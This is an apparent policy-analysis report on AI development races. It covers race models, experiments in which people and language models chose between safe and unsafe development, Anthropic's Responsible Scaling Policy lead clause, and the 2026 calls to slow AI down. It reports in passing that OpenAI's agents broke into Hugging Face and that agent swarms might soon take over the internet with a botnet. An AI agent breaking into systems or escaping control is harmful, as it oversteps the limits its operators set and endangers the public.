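But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategy earns more, and found that safety tends to spread only if

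p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At any risk between them, everyone would do better if all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. This range widens with more than two competitors, because one unsafe competitor can beat a group of safe ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found less unsafe development when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. That may not help much in frontier AI, where a few companies all compete with one another.

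### The experiment with people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the game into an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine.

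The player ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Each round, players also earned 1 token each if both chose the safe option and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, and that player then lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

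| Maximum risk | Expected tokens each if both are always safe | Expected tokens each if both are always unsafe | How often people chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their two main predictions, that people would choose unsafe less often at a 90 percent risk than at a 60 percent risk, and that choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often people chose unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe just as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent, even though the expected payoff for two players who always chose unsafe was only a quarter as large at 90 percent.

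People chose the unsafe option more often in the 10 percent group, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The researchers added that group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A lead of half a step is enough to win, so a player needs only one more unsafe round than the rival. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player who is unsafe once faces a 10 percent risk even when the maximum is 90 percent. That player earns about 99 tokens on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize.

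### Did players take fewer risks when they were ahead?

Fernández Domingos and Han found their results on race position by looking for other patterns in the data after their predictions failed. These exploratory results are hypotheses for future experiments to test.

They estimated how a player's situation changed the odds of an unsafe choice, meaning the chance of choosing unsafe divided by the chance of choosing safe. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step further ahead cut those odds by about a quarter (the coefficient was −0.296, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.296) ≈ 0.74). For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe 58 percent of the time, the average in the experiment, being one step further ahead would lower the chance to 51 percent.

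This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, where the usual cutoff is 0.05). If the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

The effect also depended on the previous round. For players who had been unsafe in it, the researchers found a positive interaction of 0.466, which more than cancels the −0.296. Adding the coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation.

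| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

So a lead was associated with more caution mainly among players who were already being careful. In simpler analyses, which estimate one effect for all four situations, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, but the difference was not significant. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is therefore weak.

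Both players started level, so one could gain a one-step lead only by being unsafe in two more rounds than the rival. Leaders were therefore often people who were already more willing to be unsafe. If being ahead made players more cautious, this difference could hide it, and including first-round choices in the analysis only partly corrects for that.

Players responded much more clearly to their rivals' moves. After a player had made a safe move, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just made an unsafe one (p = 0.002). For the average player above, that would raise the chance from 58 to 72 percent, about the same increase as for falling two steps behind. The analysis doesn't prove that the rival's last move caused the response, since both players were also reacting to earlier rounds.

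### AI models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The OpenAI and Google models were all small and cheap, although the paper's title calls the models "frontier".

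In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, while the Google models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also responded differently to risk, as the table shows for the five smaller ones.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
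|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Most of the models also varied less from race to race than people did. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its races fitting none of the patterns.

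Pham and colleagues also tried to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. For people, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight and the size of the lead only 14 percent, though the predictions were barely better than guessing. For GPT-5-nano, the size of the lead carried the most weight, at 44 percent.

The researchers also ran races between three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't contradict the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, and adding companies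 also changed the payments in each round.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in first place or tied for first, and 33 percent when it was last. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker: it was then unsafe 63 percent of the time in first place and 50 percent in last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is the same selection problem as in the experiment with people, since the companies that had been unsafe most often were in front. The instructions mattered far more than position. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

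It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. AI models are therefore a poor substitute for people in these experiments, and their results are better evidence of how a model responds to its instructions than of how a developer would use a lead.

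### When some players start ahead

A better way to study leads is to assign them in advance. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did this with 94 people in 470 races to win a patent. In each round, two players each chose to invest 0, 1 or 2 points in research, and the first to reach 16 points won the race. Some pairs started level, while in others one player had a head start of two or four points. Players swapped roles between races.

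Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In the longer races, players invested an average of 1.65 points a round when tied, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Leaders invested slightly less than tied players, as supporters of a large lead would hope, but followers cut their investment much more. In *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier patent-race experiment, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were reasonably close.

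Followers slowed down in patent races but may have taken more risks in the AI race game, perhaps because patent races have no safety choice. In a patent race, a follower who invests heavily and still loses has wasted the money. In the AI race game, unsafe development earns more in every round, and a player who loses can't suffer a setback. A large lead might therefore discourage rivals from spending on a hopeless race but give them little reason to spend more on safety.

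Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This suggests that a lead could make it harder for developers to agree on a shared pace, and that even evenly matched rivals might abandon such an agreement when the prize seems close.

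Sports provide evidence from competitions with much higher stakes. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the world and European championships. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight is riskier. Lifters in sixth place attempted 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Lifters took less risk further down the rankings, and below 17th place they were about as cautious as leaders. Followers seem to take the most risk when they still have a realistic chance of catching up.

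Leaders may also take more risks when a rival is close behind. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) found that bench-pressers attempted heavier weights under pressure from rivals just below them as well as just above. A company with a rival one month behind could feel similar pressure, even if the best foreign developer is much further back.

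But not every study finds these effects. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* studied professional teams and found no support for the theory that those behind take more risks in the final stage.

### Do small games tell us anything about companies and states?

The AI race experiment tested individuals rather than organisations, which is probably a more serious weakness than its small stakes. Weightlifters competing for Olympic medals also take more risks when they are slightly behind, so this behaviour isn't limited to people playing for £2. Generalising to organisations is harder because a participant decides within two minutes and answers to nobody, while a company has managers, safety staff, investors and regulators who can push it in either direction. The study of professional teams also suggests that findings about individuals may not carry over.

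In the experiment, an unsafe player could lose only its own earnings, and only if it won or tied, whereas a serious AI accident could harm the public and every competitor, including the careful ones. Companies might take more risks than the players did because others would bear much of the harm, or fewer because a disaster would be much worse than losing a few pounds.

After every round, the players also saw each player's choice, progress and accumulated risk. Real developers can see when a rival releases a model, but not how much testing it skipped. Players matched unsafe moves they had seen, whereas a company may respond to suspicion alone. If companies behave like the players, showing rivals that a developer is being careful could do more for safety than giving that developer a longer lead.

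The experiment is even less like a race between states. A player who lost kept their small earnings and faced no further danger, but a government may fear that losing would leave it permanently weaker. In theory, that fear makes a follower more reckless, so the experiment could understate the risks a state would take when it is behind.

None of these experiments gives some players a head start and then lets them choose between safe and unsafe development. Combining Kassab and Xie's starting positions with the AI race game would show more directly whether a lead makes people careful, and whether a longer lead has a larger effect.

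## What have companies promised and done when ahead?

Some AI companies have written down how their safety measures depend on their rivals. The most specific promise is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since February 2026, the policy has committed Anthropic to delaying very capable models until it can show they are safe, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

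### How the policy came to depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and required stricter safeguards at each one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, required Anthropic to pause training on any model at least as capable as one it couldn't yet provide the required security for.

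The safeguards depended on what Anthropic's own models could do, not on its position in the race, but a footnote made an exception. If a rival passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had a narrower exception, only for an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

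Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if its rivals were careless. Version 3, from February 2026, starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The change affects future ones, such as protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, which Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to achieve alone.

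### The three scenarios

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
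| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying as needed |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

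A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. That would mean two years of normal progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

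The first scenario limits how long Anthropic has to wait. The policy doesn't say how long a "significant" lead is, so suppose it means at least two months. If Anthropic is six months ahead and stops while its closest rival carries on at normal speed, it loses a month of its lead every month. Therefore

longest promised delay = lead − smallest significant lead = 6 − 2 = 4 months

With a six-month lead, Anthropic could finish three months of safety work and still be three months ahead, but if the work took eight months, the promise would expire before the work was done. The limit depends on the closest rival, so a long lead over Chinese developers doesn't extend the promise if an American rival is only a month behind.

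The second scenario doesn't require a lead. It resembles the arrangement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company holds back as long as the other does. But a single careless competitor with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from the promise.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is probably when safety is most at risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

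### Why Anthropic dropped the old promise

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced version 3. It said it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic added that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that a company acting alone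 might be unable to put some of the required safeguards in place, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought the company might reach the next capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards required at those thresholds ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He thinks some companies not far behind would see such a pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that it would persuade governments to act, because Anthropic couldn't prove that its models were dangerous and would seem to be raising a false alarm.

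Karnofsky's other main argument is that the new policy makes it easier to be honest about risk. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very damaging pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The new policy requires regular reports on how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and the company can now admit to a high risk without automatically having to stop.

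Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so he is defending his employer as well as his own work. But a company gains little by admitting that its policy put pressure on its risk assessments, which makes that part of his account easier to believe. He also says he doesn't expect a policy like this to make any frontier company slow down much, though he thinks a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat.

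### Is the new policy weaker?

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to see it more positively. They think the decision makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and pausing would have been a credible warning to everyone else. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

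They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding new forms of transparency. Even Anthropic's transparency relies mostly on the company setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

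A more serious criticism is that Anthropic abandoned the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of having made a binding commitment. If it could rewrite the old rule when the rule became inconvenient, it could do the same with the lead clause. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the old policy always had an exception, and that the company explained the change openly before reaching the relevant thresholds. This answers the charge of dishonesty better than the concern about reliability. Anthropic's board must approve any change and consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outside body can block it.

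Anthropic's argument that a responsible company must keep up with irresponsible ones works only if Anthropic stays noticeably more careful while it competes, or if being near the front lets it improve how others behave. If it moves as fast as a careless rival and its safeguards are no better, its good intentions don't make its models any safer.

### Does the lead clause apply now?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on its current ones. Anthropic's policy allows it to rely on expectations because an acceleration shows up in test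 scores only after the research behind it has happened.

Anthropic may meet the first condition of the leading scenario, depending on how soon it expects to have a highly capable model, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell. The second condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The public evidence suggests otherwise, since OpenAI's best public model is roughly level with Anthropic's.

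The second scenario doesn't seem to apply either. It requires strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only months earlier. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic has reached the capability threshold but neither promise to delay is in force.

In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, so it is unclear which scenario the company thinks it is in. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering updating the policy again, to preserve human control over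 the development of frontier models.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released by early November. These models could put Anthropic well ahead, but it can't test its rivals' unreleased models, so it will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close. Without that evidence, the clause doesn't require a delay. If Anthropic had instead promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close, the same uncertainty would make it more cautious.

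Even the capability threshold depends on close judgements. In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that it was 1.97-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

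Meeting the threshold has some effect even without a lead. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, an outside expert has to review the full report. These measures could make development safer, but they don't require the company to slow down.

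### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause much like Anthropic's old footnote. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a minimum that Anthropic's footnote didn't set. But safeguards could still fall a long way if each company stays only slightly safer than the most careless one.

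The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. This is vaguer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's clause, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had broken a promise.

OpenAI's 2018 charter covers what the company would do if it were behind. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This promise could end a race without anyone needing a lead, because the follower would drop out. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough.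 It would also have to give up the race just when winning seemed most valuable.

Of these promises, only Anthropic's commits the company to being more careful because it is ahead. The OpenAI and Google clauses let a company take fewer precautions if its rivals are careless, whether or not it is ahead.

### What the companies have done

The table lists some decisions we can use to test whether companies with a lead are more careful. Each company's position in the race is approximate, since outsiders can compare only released models.

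| Decision | Position at the time | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Several months ahead, by its own account | Sales and part of its public lead |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 to January 2027 | About level with OpenAI | At least six weeks |
| OpenAI pauses some development, summer 2026 | About level with Anthropic | Development time |
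| OpenAI shortens safety testing, reported in April 2025 | Usually slightly ahead | Nothing in speed, but some testing |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best evidence that a lead can allow a developer to be more cautious. Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking skills, and Amodei later wrote that holding it back had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The lead also made the restriction more useful, because attackers could have used a rival's model instead if one with the same skills had already been on sale.

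A lead probably wasn't the only reason Anthropic delayed releasing Mythos. The danger was immediate and easy to demonstrate, and partners such as Firefox's developers could use the extra time to fix their software. Anthropic also kept using Mythos itself, so delaying the release didn't slow its research. The evidence that Anthropic was several months ahead comes mainly from Amodei. Among public models, its best was about a month behind OpenAI's at the end of May.

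### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's more recent delay affects development directly. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to at least January 2027. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company says the delay helped it put more people on security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

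Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay. Over several months, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. These moves may add to the slowdown from the six-week delay. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. Falling behind by that much matters when two companies are almost level, but it is much less than the five points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

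A comfortable lead doesn't explain this decision well, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, before Fable 5.2 briefly put it clearly ahead. The work also protects Anthropic's business, which may partly explain the decision. One aim was to make its model weights harder to steal, and a theft could erase any lead it has. Companies probably find this kind of safety work easier to justify than work that benefits only the public.

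Tech Trenches suspects that publicity was also a motive. Anthropic released new models 10 days before its shares began trading and drew attention to the delay 11 days after. The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Outsiders never saw the original training schedule, so they can't check how long the delay is. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something in the schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus would be legally risky.

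Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research can continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts building its successors. Six waits would then add only 84 days, or less if other work continued at full speed during them.

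Amodei hopes such measures will spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company but concedes that it also works for others. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this concession weakens the case for racing to stay ahead, because a company could set the same example from second place.

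### OpenAI's pauses and shorter tests

OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face. That accident explains the timing much better than a lead does, since Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly equal public models that June. In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and so still had a new model to sell. A company with a recent product on the market can lose less by delaying the next one, even without a secure lead.

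Being slightly ahead hasn't always made OpenAI more careful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, but it leaves less time to find problems that appear only after long use. OpenAI set most of the records on Epoch's index in this period, but its rivals were close behind.

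## How did governments and rivals answer the 2026 call to slow down?

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the heads of rival American companies backed him within hours. The American and Chinese governments rejected the idea. By December, six companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, and the two governments had agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

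### What Amodei proposed

As late as January 2026, Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he said he had changed his mind because, since the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

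He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can see what can go wrong with current models, so he believes those working on safety could make good use of an extra year or two. His plan has three steps.

| Step | Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
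| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders such as METR work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way | No shared limit on speed |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause | A US-China dialogue and a planned channel for incidents |

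The plan relies on preserving the American lead while democracies slow down. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips from China, stopping smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation.

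Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his wish for the United States to have the most powerful AI. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that Americans will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh every other source of national power. Amodei has to answer that the extra time will let researchers solve the control problem, but nobody can promise that it will.

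### What his rivals agreed to

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They committed to much less than those endorsements suggest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he added that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

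Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his earlier idea that competitors should review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path and linked it to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would also test models before release. Both ideas, which Sharma (2026) describes in *From AI race to AI brakes*, could delay releases, but neither would directly slow development inside the companies. Google later released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

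Of the three, only Altman made a new commitment, and it was about evaluators rather than the pace of development. Embedded evaluators could later help companies slow down by confirming to each that its rivals have done so too. But the blogger Zvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

### Why Washington and Beijing refused

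President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". He called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Some commentators agreed with him, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

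A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the plan as unfair and described the call for safety rules as an attempt to restrain Chinese competitors, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Trump had dismissed the danger, but Xi said at the summit that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

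Trump and Beijing object to different parts of the plan. Trump rejects the slowdown because he thinks it would help China, but he already limits China's access to chips, though less strictly than Amodei would like. Beijing objects to the plan's barriers, which it thinks would hurt China, and has little reason to mind if American companies slow down.

This makes the third step hard. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would also fit the Chinese account of pacing as containment.

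### The same lead, opposite conclusions

Trump and Amodei both think the United States is ahead and should stay ahead. Amodei concludes that the lead leaves room to slow down a little, while Trump concludes that the country mustn't risk its advantage. ChinaTalk and Parrack side with Amodei, since both think the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

The disagreement has little to do with the size of the lead. Trump has put it at 12 to 18 months, while Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If a bigger lead made people more willing to slow down, Trump should be more willing than Amodei, but he is less so. David Sacks reached the same conclusion as Trump, even though his estimate of the lead was much lower.

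Amodei's change of mind also had little to do with the lead. Both reasons he gave were about the danger from AI itself, and Kimi K3 had, if anything, narrowed the lead between his January and September statements.

The two sides disagree mainly about that danger. Using a lead for safety work achieves nothing if fear of AI is a hoax, but even a few months of it could matter a lot if Amodei is right about what a misaligned swarm could soon do. The two-country model by Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result. With the same lead, the leader switches from racing to pausing once it fears losing control enough.

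They also differ on whether the United States can protect its lead by slowing its rival. The New Indian Express uses the same model to argue that Amodei relies too much on slowing China. It classes his plan as the case where the leader pauses and the follower races, which ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That is correct, though a follower with fewer chips would still be less likely to win. Persuading Beijing of the danger would do more than limiting its chips, and The New Indian Express complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with China.

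### Critics who suspect self-interest

Many critics asked why a company near the front of the race wanted everyone to slow down just before selling shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition encourages recklessness but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition. He also objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not appeal to investors.

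Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, makes a related complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), arguing that established companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and keeping newcomers out. He also says Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Self-interest may explain part of Amodei's plan, though that doesn't show the plan is wrong. Anthropic would gain from the export controls and the limits on distillation, and compulsory audits would burden small companies more than large ones. But Amodei also wants a waiting period before new models can help build their successors. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day version does, it would hold back the leader most.

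Karpf's objection to self-regulation is stronger, because in September Amodei wanted companies to start coordinating voluntarily while they waited for laws. By November he was saying that nobody should rely only on large technology companies regulating themselves.

### Critics who think pacing is too little

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An American ban would bind the leading American developers but not the Chinese developers behind them, so its success would depend on how long the Chinese developers took to catch up, or on China agreeing to a similar ban.

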